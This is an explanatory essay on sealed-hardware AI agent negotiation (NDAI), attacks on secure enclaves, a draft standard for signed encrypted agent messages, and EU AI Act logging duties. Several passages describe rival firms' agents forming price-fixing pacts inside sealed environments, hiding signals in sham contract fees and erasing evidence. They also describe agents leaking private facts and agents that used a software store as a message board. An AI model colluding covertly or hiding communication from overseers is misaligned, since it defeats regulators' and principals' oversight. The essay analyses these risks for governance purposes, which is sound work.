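Some bargains work only if nobody can check what the agents told each other, and the sale of an idea is the standard example. A buyer does not know what an idea is worth until it has seen the idea, and by then it no longer needs to pay. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a fundamental paradox in the demand for information.

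*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents negotiate the sale of an inventor's idea inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs a program the processor's owner cannot read or alter. (The name combines AI with NDA, a non-disclosure agreement.) The inventor's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent. If they agree on a price, the program gives the idea to the buyer and the money to the inventor. Otherwise it erases everything, including what the buyer's agent learned. A human negotiator could not forget the idea on request. Neither the inventor nor the buyer can read the agents' messages, because a buyer who could read them would get the idea without paying.

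### Why existing protection falls short

Non-disclosure agreements and patents help inventors only after someone has misused their idea. The inventor then has to notice the misuse, prove it and usually go to court. Stephenson and colleagues cite research on 1,600 start-ups which found that many never formed a relationship with an investor, perhaps because the founders feared imitation.

A zero-knowledge proof could show what an invention does without revealing how, but the buyer has to know what to ask. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer hears that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, expects a forklift and receives an elephant. The proof can also reveal too much, because rivals who know that a problem has a solution will search harder for it. An agent that inspects the whole idea can look for drawbacks nobody thought to mention, and it keeps none of what it learned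 if the talks fail.

### The bargain step by step

The model has one seller, one buyer and one idea, whose value only the seller knows. The buyer knows the highest possible value and considers every value below it equally likely. The seller could earn a fixed share of the value without the buyer's help. If the buyer sees any part of the idea in the open, it can take that part without paying, and the seller then earns nothing from that part.

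1. Both sides decide whether to send agents. If either refuses, they are back to bargaining in the open.
2. The buyer gives its agent a budget. The seller gives its agent as much of the idea as the hardware can safely protect.
3. The seller's agent shows the idea, and the agents work out how to split its value.
4. The buyer's agent makes an offer or leaves. The seller's agent checks the offer against the split and accepts or leaves.
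5. If both accept, the program exchanges the idea for the payment. If either leaves or time runs out, it deletes the session.

The agents give each side what it would earn without a deal plus half of the extra value the deal creates. A seller that could earn a share *a* of the value without a deal therefore receives (1 + *a*)/2 of it. Stephenson and colleagues prove that, with accurate agents and secure hardware, the only stable outcome is full disclosure and a sale that leaves both sides better off.

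Suppose an engineer has invented a rustproof coating for hinges. It is worth $500,000 to a hinge maker that invests in it, but she could earn only 20% of that, or $100,000, on her own. The hinge maker knows that no such coating is worth more than $1 million. In an open negotiation it could take the coating and pay nothing, so the engineer discloses nothing and keeps her $100,000. In the sealed environment, a deal adds $400,000 of value, and the price is

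$100,000 + ½ × $400,000 = $300,000.

| Arrangement | Value shown to the buyer's agent | Engineer earns | Hinge maker earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open negotiation | None | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Sealed, accurate agents | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Sealed, but safe only for secrets worth up to $200,000 | $200,000 | $180,000 | $80,000 | $260,000 |
| Sealed, offers up to $200,000 too high or too low | $500,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 |
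| Sealed, offers up to $400,000 too high or too low, budget of $600,000 | $500,000 | $293,750 | $6,250 | $300,000 |

If the hardware can protect only $200,000 worth of the coating, the engineer sells that part for $120,000 and makes $60,000 from the rest by herself. Both sides still gain, but only if she can divide the idea. Someone selling a single formula may have to reveal all of it or none.

### When the agent pays the wrong price

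The last two rows of the table give averages for a buyer's agent that makes random errors. With errors of up to $200,000, half of its offers fall below $300,000. The engineer's agent rejects them, the talks end, and she is left with her $100,000. The other offers average $400,000, so the hinge maker gains an average of $100,000 when a sale goes through and $50,000 across all offers.

The budget cap limits the damage from larger errors. A coating worth the maximum of $1 million would sell for $600,000, so the hinge maker never needs to give its agent more than that. Stephenson and colleagues find that, on average across all possible inventions, the hinge maker stops gaining when errors can reach $400,000 without a cap, or $600,000 with one, on the scale of this example.

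They conclude that caps and acceptance thresholds preserve most of the gains from trade. Their derivation does not support this, because any underpayment ends the talks, so half of all sales fail and half of the gain is lost, even if the errors are tiny. The buyer's agent could add a small allowance to each offer, but at the very large errors in the derivation this is worthwhile only if the seller's share is below one half, and the equal split always gives the seller more than that.

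A simpler remedy is to let the buyer's agent offer again after a rejection. If its errors are independent from one offer to the next, it will eventually offer at least $300,000, and with errors of up to $200,000 the accepted price will still average $400,000. The hinge maker then earns $100,000 on average instead of $50,000, and the two sides together keep the full $500,000 of value. The engineer could also tell her agent to accept anything above $100,000, but the hinge maker could then underpay on purpose and call it an error.

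### What attestation proves

The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this lets customers confirm that the hardware ran the code they wanted. So before she hands over the coating, the engineer can check that the program deletes failed sessions.

Attestation can identify the language model behind each agent, but it cannot predict what that model will do. It also does not prove that the program is free of faults or that the bargain is wise or lawful. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individuals, concludes that reaching an agreement does not prove that an agent represented its principal faithfully. If the engineer's agent accepts a low price because it misunderstood the coating, she cannot detect the mistake because she sees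 only the price.

The engineer's agent could also say too much. The model allows the seller's agent to err only by disclosing too little, but *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes negotiating agents that leaked private facts nobody had asked for. Details of the coating are safe inside the sealed environment, but if the agent mentions that the engineer needs money by Friday, the buyer's agent can use this against her at once.

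The hinge maker has to rely on its agent's judgement of the coating. An agent might test software inside the sealed environment, but testing a coating takes weeks in salt water. Deletion also removes evidence that either side might want later. If the talks fail and the hinge maker sells a similar coating a year later, neither side can show whether it stole the engineer's.

### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

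Stephenson and colleagues accept that no hardware is perfectly secure. They suggest splitting the encrypted idea among several cloud providers, so that a thief would need the shares of at least *k* of them. If *k* providers conspire to steal an idea of value *V*, each gains *V*/*k* if nobody catches them. With probability *q* somebody does, and each pays a penalty *C*. Theft does not pay as long as

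*V* ≤ *kqC*/(1 − *q*).

In the paper's example, three of five providers have to conspire, and the chance of detection is 4.4%. The penalty for each provider is $7.5 billion, an estimate of all the future profit it would lose from this kind of service. The formula gives a limit of about $1 billion.

Stephenson and colleagues call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the result depends heavily on them. The 4.4% figure is based on the assumption that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to notice. If each provider's chance of being caught were independent of the others', the limit would fall to about $340 million. The size of the penalty matters even more. If three server owners had only $1 million each to lose, ideas worth more than about $138,000 would be unprotected, including the engineer's coating.

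Such people can now attack the hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from second-hand parts for under $1,000, that observes a server's memory. Someone with physical access and control of the operating system can use it to extract the keys that sign attestations. They can then forge an attestation and run the agents on an unprotected machine without the engineer's check detecting it. The researchers also showed that a dishonest operator could profit undetected in one system that handles millions of dollars a month. If *q* is close to zero, the value the hardware can protect is also close to zero.

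Intel and AMD, whose processors the attack affects, do not promise protection against physical attacks. But some attacks need only software, including one from 2023, listed in a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, that defeated part of AMD's protection. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have started to check that a machine is in a known data centre. This makes a physical attack harder, but the engineer then has to trust the cloud company as well as the processor.

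### Agents that do not trust the room

A seller's agent might also fail to use the protection it has. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models act as inventors' agents and answer an investor's questions about an invention. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much it disclosed. Over 2,000 runs, the average score was 0.30 when the agent learned that it was not in a sealed environment and 0.45 when its instructions included a claim that it was. A successful attestation check raised the score only to 0.47, while a failed one cut it to 0.09.

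The models differed widely. Passing the check raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.24 to 0.64 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.57 to 0.16. On average, claiming security also had a larger effect than proving it, so a dishonest buyer might learn more just by saying that the room is sealed.

The engineer's own software could solve part of this problem simply, by verifying the attestation and releasing the coating to her agent only if the check succeeds. The language model would then not have to weigh the evidence. She could also instruct the agent to disclose everything. The experiment measured a single reply, and an agent might reveal more as the talks continued. Bottazzi and Park simulated the sealed environment, partly because outsiders could not have read the replies in a real one. The same secrecy would make it hard to find out how well agents bargain in practice.

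### How far anyone has built it

The components needed for this kind of bargaining already exist. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites tests in which sealed processing on a widely used NVIDIA chip reduced performance by no more than 7%, so running a language model this way is practical. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an agent that ran in sealed hardware and had sole control of its X account.

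The nearest working use is in cryptocurrency trading. Flashbots' *Enabling TEE searching for Protect fast mode* describes trading programs that run in sealed hardware and receive the full details of users' transactions. The programs can look for profitable trades but cannot use the details to trade ahead of the users, who should receive larger refunds as a result. Miller is affiliated with Flashbots, which has a commercial interest in this claim.

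*awesome ndai*, a hackathon reading list on the sale of ideas, collects tutorials, test environments and demonstrations, but includes no completed sale of an invention. Many of its entries use dstack, a toolkit for sealed applications. Chuang and colleagues broke dstack's guarantees. Bottazzi and Park built a prototype that compared two people's private profiles and revealed them only if they were a good match, but found the results too inconsistent to use as a test.

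### Who gets the gains

Stephenson and colleagues count only the buyer's and seller's gains, but sealed sales also affect other people. Arrow pointed out that once information exists, it is efficient to distribute it freely. A sealed sale gives the coating to one hinge maker, while a patent would publish it for others to study and improve on. If secrets become easier to sell, inventors may apply for fewer patents. Customers are still better off than if the engineer had kept the coating to herself, so sealed sales are most valuable where inventors would otherwise disclose nothing.

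Credible forgetting can also harm the person whose information the program forgets. Schlegel and Sun describe a shop that offers the same customer an item on two days. The customer values the item at between $0 and $100 a day, but the shop doesn't know the exact amount. If the shop remembers the first day, it charges $30 and raises the price to $60 if the customer buys. Customers who foresee this often refuse the first offer, and the shop earns $45 on average. A shop that provably forgets charges $50 each day and earns $50 on average. But the customer's average gain falls from $32.50 to $25, so the customer loses more than the shop gains.

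Similarly, a company could use a sealed negotiation to consider a takeover without driving up the target's share price. Schlegel and Sun count this as a benefit, but part of the saving comes from shareholders who sell for less than they would if they knew a buyer was interested. Privacy does not necessarily make a bargain better, and the case for sealed negotiation is strongest when a deal creates value that would not otherwise exist.

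### Two rivals in the same room

The hardware cannot distinguish a negotiation between an engineer and a hinge maker from one between two hinge suppliers. The suppliers' agents could enter a sealed environment, compare costs, agree not to quote below $2.80 and leave with only a price for each company to charge. If an authority later demanded the messages, they would no longer exist.

The room could also make the pact easier to enforce. In the earlier model of two suppliers, a supplier with a discount factor of 0.4 would break the pact, because undercutting was worth $200 and keeping to the high price only $167. Suppose each supplier first deposits $40 with the program, which pays it to the rival if the supplier's public price falls below the agreed level. Undercutting is then worth only $160, less than keeping to the high price, so the pact holds. Cartels cannot enforce their agreements in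 court, so a program that enforced them could matter more than the secrecy.

In one early trial, however, Bottazzi and Park let AI players in the board game Diplomacy negotiate secret pacts under the NDAI rules. The players formed fewer and weaker alliances than with ordinary messages, possibly because they did not trust the protection. This offers little long-term reassurance, since anything that teaches agents to trust secure hardware when discussing an invention would also make them more willing to use it to form a cartel.

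### Refusing deals and keeping records

A program could refuse certain deals in several ways. It could check the participants' identities and turn away companies that compete with each other. This would stop the two hinge suppliers, but it would also block an honest sale of the coating from one to the other. The program could instead release only a standard contract with an item, a payment and a delivery date, leaving no space for a promise about other customers' prices. The suppliers could still hide a signal in the contract, for example a sham fee of $280 to mean $2.80. Another language model could read the talks and block suspicious deals, but nobody outside could review its mistakes.

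Attestation would let an authority confirm that a particular room enforces these restrictions, but not that the suppliers have no second room with a more permissive program. Restrictions would therefore work best where companies need access to something the rule-maker controls, such as a marketplace or a public tender.

The other option is to keep a record that can be opened only under set conditions. The program could encrypt the transcript and divide the key among, say, a court, an independent trustee and the parties, so that no one could read it alone. But a record of the idea would then remain after the talks, and the engineer would have to trust the holders of the key as well as the hardware.

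That drawback is much smaller if the program keeps records only of successful talks. When talks fail, the agents take nothing out of the secure hardware, so they cannot take out a price agreement. The fact of failure could itself serve as a prearranged signal, but it conveys very little. A pact between rivals has to produce some result, so the program would keep the record of that session. The engineer would still have full protection in the case she fears most, in which the hinge maker sees the coating and does not buy it. After a sale she has her money, and the remaining risk falls mainly on the hinge maker.

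Even a complete record covers only the negotiation itself. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026), which presents a system for private bargaining with audit trails, acknowledges that the system cannot stop people from colluding elsewhere and using their agents to produce a record that shows no collusion.

The parties have little reason to choose conditions that help an investigator. Cloud companies could impose such conditions, but they would be competing for customers who want secrecy. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that governments certify secure hardware, subsidise shared facilities and clarify who is liable for leaks. Their proposals do not mention cartels, but a government that pays for or certifies a facility could require a restricted contract and a sealed record in return. A competition authority would be well placed to write those terms. A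 court should decide when to open a record, so that the authority seeking the evidence does not also control access to it.

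## A proposed standard for encrypted agent messages that leave evidence

When a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent exchange diagnoses, no outsider should be able to read them, but months later one side may have to prove what the other told it. The two organisations therefore usually need to keep a record, whereas a sealed environment that erases failed talks suits an inventor. *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) proposes a message format for this situation. The format is one person's draft, not an adopted standard, and builds on A2A, a protocol that lets agents of different organisations give each other tasks.

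### What A2A protects and records

Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. By April 2026, more than 150 organisations supported it, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026).

An agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Another agent can then send it a task and track progress until the result comes back. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that neither agent sees the other's memory, tools, model or plans. A hospital's agent can therefore ask an insurer's agent to approve an operation without giving it access to the patient database.

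AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial summary, quotes the main security rules of version 1.0. Production systems must use HTTPS, the encryption that protects ordinary websites, and a server must authenticate every request. HTTPS encrypts messages only in transit, so a gateway between the hospital and the insurer can read them. The login details travel outside the message, so a saved copy of the message does not prove who wrote it. Agents can sign their cards, but the signature only proves who wrote the card.

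A2A also limits which tasks an agent can look up. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that a server must check an agent's permission before running any search that might reveal whether a task exists.

A2A's guide for businesses recommends that both sides keep detailed logs, linked by a task number. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an add-on that also logs the steps an agent takes. However, each organisation keeps its own log and could edit it, so in a dispute the hospital and the insurer might produce different versions of the same message.

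### Three gaps and the proposed remedies

Chapman identifies three gaps in A2A and similar protocols. Intermediaries can read the messages. The recipient has no lasting proof of what the other agent stated. A sender that shares data for only one purpose cannot attach that limit in a form the recipient's software will check.

The remedy for the first gap is Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a standard for encrypted group conversations that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol*, by Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues, describes how group members share a secret, from which their software derives a separate key for each message. When a member joins or leaves, the group moves to a new secret that only current members receive, so newcomers cannot read earlier messages and former members cannot read later ones.

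Members also renew their own keys every few hours or days, which locks out an intruder who has copied the old ones. They delete each message key after use, so someone who breaks in later cannot decrypt old messages. MLS arranges the members in a tree, so one member of a group of 1,024 can renew its keys by sending about ten encrypted packages instead of 1,023. The hospital's agent and the insurer's agent would form a group of only two.

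For the second gap, Chapman proposes a "Governed Object", a message in a fixed format that the sending agent signs. The agent's identifier is its public key written as text, so anyone who has the object can check the signature without contacting a server, even if the company that ran the agent has closed. The agent must use the same key in the encrypted group, which stops an attacker from joining under another agent's name.

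The third remedy is a purpose label inside the signed object, usually with an expiry date. The recipient's software must reject any purpose that is not on a list set by its own operator. The recipient may not use the data for anything but the labelled purpose, or keep it past the expiry date, unless the law requires it to.

### A request for a knee operation

Suppose the hospital's agent asks the insurer's agent to approve a knee replacement costing $30,000. The request contains the patient's number, the diagnosis and any earlier operations on the knee. The hospital labels the request "claims:preauthorisation" and sets it to expire after 30 days. It writes the cost as 3,000,000 cents because Chapman advises against decimal numbers. Two programs may write the same decimal differently, and the signature would then fail verification.

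The hospital's agent fetches the insurer's public keys, checks that they match the insurer's identifier and sets up the encrypted group. It then signs the request, encrypts it and sends it through A2A. Before the insurer's agent may act on the request, its software must check six things in order:

1. The object has the required format.
2. The signature matches the hospital's key.
3. The agent that signed the object also sent it.
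4. The object has not expired.
5. The insurer has not already accepted the same object.
6. The purpose is on the insurer's list for this kind of work.

The third check matters most in larger groups. If a clinic also belonged to the group, it could resend something the hospital had signed, and the signature would still be valid. The fifth check stops someone from presenting a payment authorisation twice.

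If the request passes, the insurer's agent returns a signed approval. The parties can then read, hold and prove different things.

| Party | Can it read the request? | What it holds | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Yes | Its own request and the insurer's signed approval | What the insurer approved |
| Insurer | Yes | Its own approval and the hospital's signed request | What the hospital stated |
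| Gateway operator | No | Addresses, sizes and times of messages | That the two agents were in contact |
| Company running either agent | Usually | Possibly a readable copy | The same as its customer, if it kept the signed objects |
| Regulator | Only if one of the others supplies a copy | What it obtains | Which key signed each object |

Chapman lists the platform that operates an agent among the intermediaries that can read messages today. The platform could still read them under the proposed encryption if it also holds the agent's keys. Preventing that would take something like the sealed hardware used for confidential bargaining.

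The encryption prevents the gateway from reading the messages, which could help competition. Without it, a company that carried requests and approvals for many insurers could collect their terms and use them to advise a rival, much as RealPage did with rents.

### What the signatures prove in a dispute

Suppose the operation goes ahead and the insurer refuses to pay, claiming that the hospital never mentioned an earlier operation on the same knee. The hospital insists that it did. The insurer can produce the request, which the hospital signed and cannot easily disown. If the insurer instead denies approving the operation, the hospital can produce the signed approval.

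Each side's best evidence is therefore what the other signed. The hospital's copy of its own request is much weaker evidence, because the hospital could later sign a different version and backdate it. The signer sets the date in the object, and the draft does not require an independent timestamp.

A signed request also does not prove that anyone received it. The required fields identify the sender but not the recipient. The hospital could solve this by naming the insurer in the request and asking for a signed reply that quotes the request's number. Without that reply, it may be hard to tell whether the insurer ignored a request or never got it. Barnes and colleagues note that a delivery service cannot forge messages but can delay or drop them, and that the members cannot always detect this.

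The expiry date conflicts with the aim of keeping evidence. The insurer must delete the request after 30 days unless a law requires it to keep such records. If the dispute starts in the sixth month, the insurer may no longer have the hospital's statement, and no one can check the signature without the text it covers. The hospital and the insurer could reduce the problem by putting facts they may need to prove, such as the amount approved, in separate objects that contain no medical details and expire later.

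A signature's value as evidence also depends on who controls the key. Chapman acknowledges that an identifier only shows control of a key and that linking it to a real organisation requires something more. The hospital and the insurer could make that link by listing each other's identifiers in their contract. A thief who copies the hospital's identity key can sign in its name, and regularly renewing the encryption keys does not help because the identity key stays the same. The hospital would have to adopt a new identifier, and a court might have to decide whether a disputed request dates from before or after the theft.

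### What a regulator could obtain

An insurance regulator investigating the refusal could ask either side for the signed objects and check them itself, without the keys to the encrypted session. The gateway could supply only a record of contacts. Even if the gateway had stored the encrypted messages, the hospital's current keys would not decrypt them once both agents had deleted the old keys.

At present, a gateway that keeps logs can provide neutral evidence because it has a readable copy of the messages that neither side controls. With encryption, the gateway no longer has that copy. Signatures partly make up for the loss because they reveal any change to a message, but they do not reveal that a message is missing. If the hospital hands over seven objects, the regulator cannot tell from them whether there were originally nine.

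According to *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* (Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, 2025), the visible header of an MLS message typically shows whether the message carries content or only changes the group. If a gateway kept these headers, its records could show that nine messages with content had passed through, and the regulator could ask for the other two.

The same visible information also reduces patients' privacy. A request from a cancer clinic can reveal something about the patient even if nobody can read the diagnosis, especially if the gateway can link the request's timing to an appointment. MLS lets agents pad their messages to disguise the length, but Chapman's draft adds no protection against this kind of analysis.

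### Recipients that ignore the label

The encryption cannot stop the insurer from using the decrypted diagnosis to raise the patient's premium. Chapman acknowledges this, but overstates the value of the signed label in arguing that it "converts an undetectable breach into an attributable one". The format would not alert the hospital to the misuse. If the hospital found out some other way, its signature would prove which purpose it had stated, but it would still need evidence that the insurer received the data and misused it.

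The label is more useful against mistakes. If a request meant for the claims department reaches the insurer's marketing agent, the software will reject it because the purpose is not on that agent's list. But the software checks the purpose only when the object arrives. An agent that keeps the diagnosis in its memory might use it weeks later for another task, and the insurer would need additional software to catch that.

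Chapman also proposes an official register of purpose labels, starting with five for payments, such as placing a hold on funds and confirming a charge. A registered label would not authorise a payment, so software that moves money would still need its own confirmation step. This is a sensible precaution because the sender chooses the label.

### Parties that want no record

The format leaves evidence only if at least one side keeps its copy of the signed objects. Two hinge suppliers with a price pact would have good reason to avoid the format, because each would hold proof of the other's promise. They could use a different encrypted channel, or both delete their copies.

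Other designs would better suit people who don't want a shop to remember them. *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (Baur, 2026) proposes transactions in which agents carry signed mandates from the people they act for, disclose as little as possible and use temporary sessions. A regulator choosing between PAP and a standard that preserves evidence would have to decide which records matter enough to justify the privacy lost by keeping them.

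### Adding an auditor to the group

A regulator or an outside auditor could join the encrypted group as a third member. It would then receive the messages directly instead of relying on the hospital and the insurer to hand them over. It would have to join before the conversation starts, because MLS does not give new members access to earlier messages.

The auditor would also see every diagnosis, although it might only need to know whether the insurer answers on time. It would be one more target for thieves, too. Barnes and colleagues point out that old messages remain at risk until every member has deleted its keys, so one careless auditor could expose the records of many hospitals.

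The members would have to agree on who may admit an auditor. Beurdouche and colleagues explain that MLS lets any member add another and leaves any limits to the application. Chapman describes an option in which one designated agent controls membership. If the hospital's agent had that role, it could admit an auditor without the insurer's consent. The insurer's software would detect the auditor because it would have to process the change, though a person might never look. The hospital and the insurer could still open a second group without the auditor.

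For most purposes, giving the auditor signed copies afterwards seems better than adding it to the group. The hospital could hand over the approval and leave out the diagnosis, and the auditor could still verify the insurer's signature. This resembles the readable audit copy proposed for Codex, except that here the sender signs the text, so the party that stores it cannot change it unnoticed. Adding the auditor to the group is worth the extra risk only where the auditor has reason to think both sides would withhold messages.

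### The draft's standing

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and Chapman's has no formal standing there. The IETF's page lists it as an individual document that no part of the organisation has adopted. MLS, by contrast, went through public review and has the IETF's consensus. The first version of Chapman's draft is dated 28 July 2026, and the fourth, numbered 03, is dated 1 August. Version 03 was still the latest in late August and will expire on 2 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

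Chapman lists only one implementation, Atom, an open-source program from Qwixl, the company Chapman represents. It runs in a small public network. Chapman reports that Atom originally lacked several of the draft's protections, including the check that the signer of an object also sent it. Chapman noticed some of these omissions only while writing the specification. Tests based on the specification then showed that a sender could give an object a lifetime of one hour and a second expiry date years away, and Atom would follow the later date. Under the current draft, the earlier date applies.

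Version 03 also corrected the rules for groups of three or more. Previously, when a new agent joined, existing members that did not receive the change kept the old secret and could not read later messages. The draft still has no way to repair a group if only some members receive the change, so the group has to start a new session. A hospital could accept that for a routine request, but would need another way to reach the insurer in an emergency.

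Other groups are working on parts of the same problem. Microsoft's *AGENTMESH WIRE 1.0* specifies encrypted messages between agents using the Double Ratchet, a method common in two-person chat, instead of MLS. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) focuses on how agents from different organisations verify each other's identity. It is also an early draft, and was due to expire on 16 September.

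If hospitals adopt one of these designs and insurers another, their agents will have to fall back on ordinary A2A, which the gateway can read. Chapman's format is an optional extension, so an insurer can support it without cutting off hospitals that do not. Before either side relies on it for medical data, a second developer should build it from the text alone and exchange messages with Atom. Chapman found that Atom's documentation had described a different message format from the one Atom sent.

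## Rules and proposals for keeping records of agent messages

A signed message helps in a dispute only if somebody has kept it, and a company that expects trouble may prefer not to. The law can require companies to keep such messages. The EU's AI Act includes logging duties for some AI systems, although they do not apply yet. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has imposed about $2.3 billion in penalties on financial firms that failed to keep business messages, many of them sent by staff on private apps.

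### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Much of the later work on agents' records builds on a proposal by Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They define visibility as information about who uses agents, where, why and how. They assess three ways to obtain this information but do not call for any of them to become compulsory immediately.

| Measure | What it does | Who holds the information |
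|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Labels an agent's messages, payments or other output as coming from an agent, or from one particular agent | The company that runs the agent attaches it; a bank, a marketplace or another agent can read it |
| Real-time monitoring | Checks actions as they happen and flags or blocks some of them | The company that runs the agent, and the services the agent uses |
| Activity log | Stores what the agent received and sent, for later investigation | The same companies, each for the traffic it can see |

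An identifier can point to an "agent card" with details such as the underlying model, the agent's permissions and the people responsible for it. If a bank reported a fraudulent payment, a regulator could use the identifier to find the card and ask the company running the agent to shut it down.

Monitoring does not require storing the messages, which suits customers who want no copies kept. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit, because software has to decide immediately. Some harm is visible only across several agents. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest that correlated price movements may be a sign of collusion. If two hinge suppliers rent agents from different AI companies, neither company can compare the suppliers' price movements, though the marketplace could.

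Logs can reveal harm that nobody recognised at the time, so investigators may need to keep them long after an agent has stopped running. They may also need to combine the logs of an agent, its subagents and any successor that took over its work. The 2024 paper mentions that combined logs might reveal undesirable communication between agents.

The Hugging Face attack shows the limits of this approach. OpenAI had developed the agents and was running them, so it had their transcripts, and its staff had noticed the first message board weeks earlier. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog post about the paper, Chan warns that information does not reduce risks unless people have a process for acting on it.

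### Agents on private machines

Anyone who runs an agent on their own computer can leave out the identifier and the log. To deal with such agents, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could look for unusually large deployments and ask the customer for proof of monitoring. They also suggest that banks, marketplaces and other services could refuse agents that have no accepted identifier.

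The second method would reach more agents, because even a small agent usually needs outside services. The furniture maker could run its purchasing agent in its own office, but the agent would still have to identify itself to the marketplace. But an agent could evade the check by using the marketplace's website as a person would. Two suppliers' agents could also exchange messages directly, without going through a service that could require an identifier.

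Chan and colleagues worry about both methods. A few companies dominate the rental of computing power, so monitoring their customers could mean monitoring much of society. If useful services accept only agents from approved companies, users might have to use agents that log too much or don't meet their needs. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with voluntary standards, or limiting the requirement to dangerous services and business users. Courts could also be more lenient towards people who followed the standards when an agent causes harm.

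*Right to History* (2026) proposes software called PunkGo that would give people a tamper-evident record of every action an agent takes on their hardware. This would help an owner whose agent had misbehaved, but it would be less useful to a competition authority, because the owner of a colluding agent would also control the record.

### What developers have proposed since

Parts of the 2024 proposal now exist, such as A2A's Agent Cards and OpenAI's monitoring of chains of thought. Combining records from several agents remains difficult. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents (2026)* explains that existing audit systems assume one application and one transaction, but investigating agents requires matching logs from different organisations whose clocks may not be synchronised. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty (2026)* proposes a protocol for tracing decisions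 between agents but leaves its formal specification to future work.

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a record-keeping system for software development. A program records each agent's session, stores the log where the agent cannot reach it and signs a statement linking the log to the resulting code change. A checkpoint blocks any change without a valid statement. The paper describes these components but does not report a working system. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which has a commercial interest in such records and makes the software store that OpenAI's agents turned into a message board.

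### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. If a company buys an AI recruitment system, the seller is the provider and the company is the deployer.

| Provision | Who | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's whole lifetime |
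| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months |

Article 12 requires a system to be able to record logs throughout its life, but it doesn't require anyone to store every log for that long. Two other provisions, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, require companies to keep logs for longer than six months if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

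Article 12 is much less specific about what the logs must contain. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a system to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its release, and letting the deployer monitor its operation. It sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

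### Whether agents' messages are covered

None of the three provisions mentions messages between agents, so whether a system must log a message depends on how risky the system is and how relevant the message is.

A company might use one agent to read job applications and another to choose whom to interview. Recruitment is among the Act's listed fields, so the system may well be high-risk, although *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that not every system in a listed field is. If the first agent tells the second to skip anyone with a career gap, that message is evidence of possible discrimination, and the system probably could not help identify risks without recording it.

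But the provider might record only that one agent contacted the other at 10:02. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings (2026)* argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but still be too little for the human oversight that Article 14 requires. The argument is convincing for the recruitment system, because a manager who cannot read the instruction cannot tell why the second agent rejected an applicant. It does not show that Article 12 itself requires readable text.

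The words "under their control" also cause a problem. If the recruitment agents encrypted their instructions as Codex does, the employer could keep its log for six months without being able to read it. The provider might be able to decrypt the messages, but Article 19 does not clearly require it to make a readable copy for the employer. If the agents belonged to different companies, each company would keep its own part of the exchange, and these articles do not require a shared record.

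Most of the earlier cases probably fall outside these duties. Buying hinges and writing ordinary software are not among the fields the Act lists, so an investigator could not rely on its logging rules to find the suppliers' price pact or the instruction that led to the deleted table.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The duties were to apply to the listed fields from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the extra time should let businesses prepare for technical standards still being developed.

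Two of those standards concern logging. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises the drafts, under which systems would log events during routine operation, automated checks and human interventions, with details such as times, components and errors. The drafts leave the exact format open, and VDE's summary has no separate item for messages between agents. Smith reported in June 2026, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that neither standard was final. The international one had reached its final draft, a stage that normally rules out technical changes. The European one was still at the enquiry stage, so its text could still change to cover the sender, receiver and content of messages between agents.

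Some systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements as long as the design stays the same. This exemption could cover a recruitment system released in November 2027. A significant change in design would end the exemption, but providers and authorities may disagree about whether a new language model or a new message channel counts as one.

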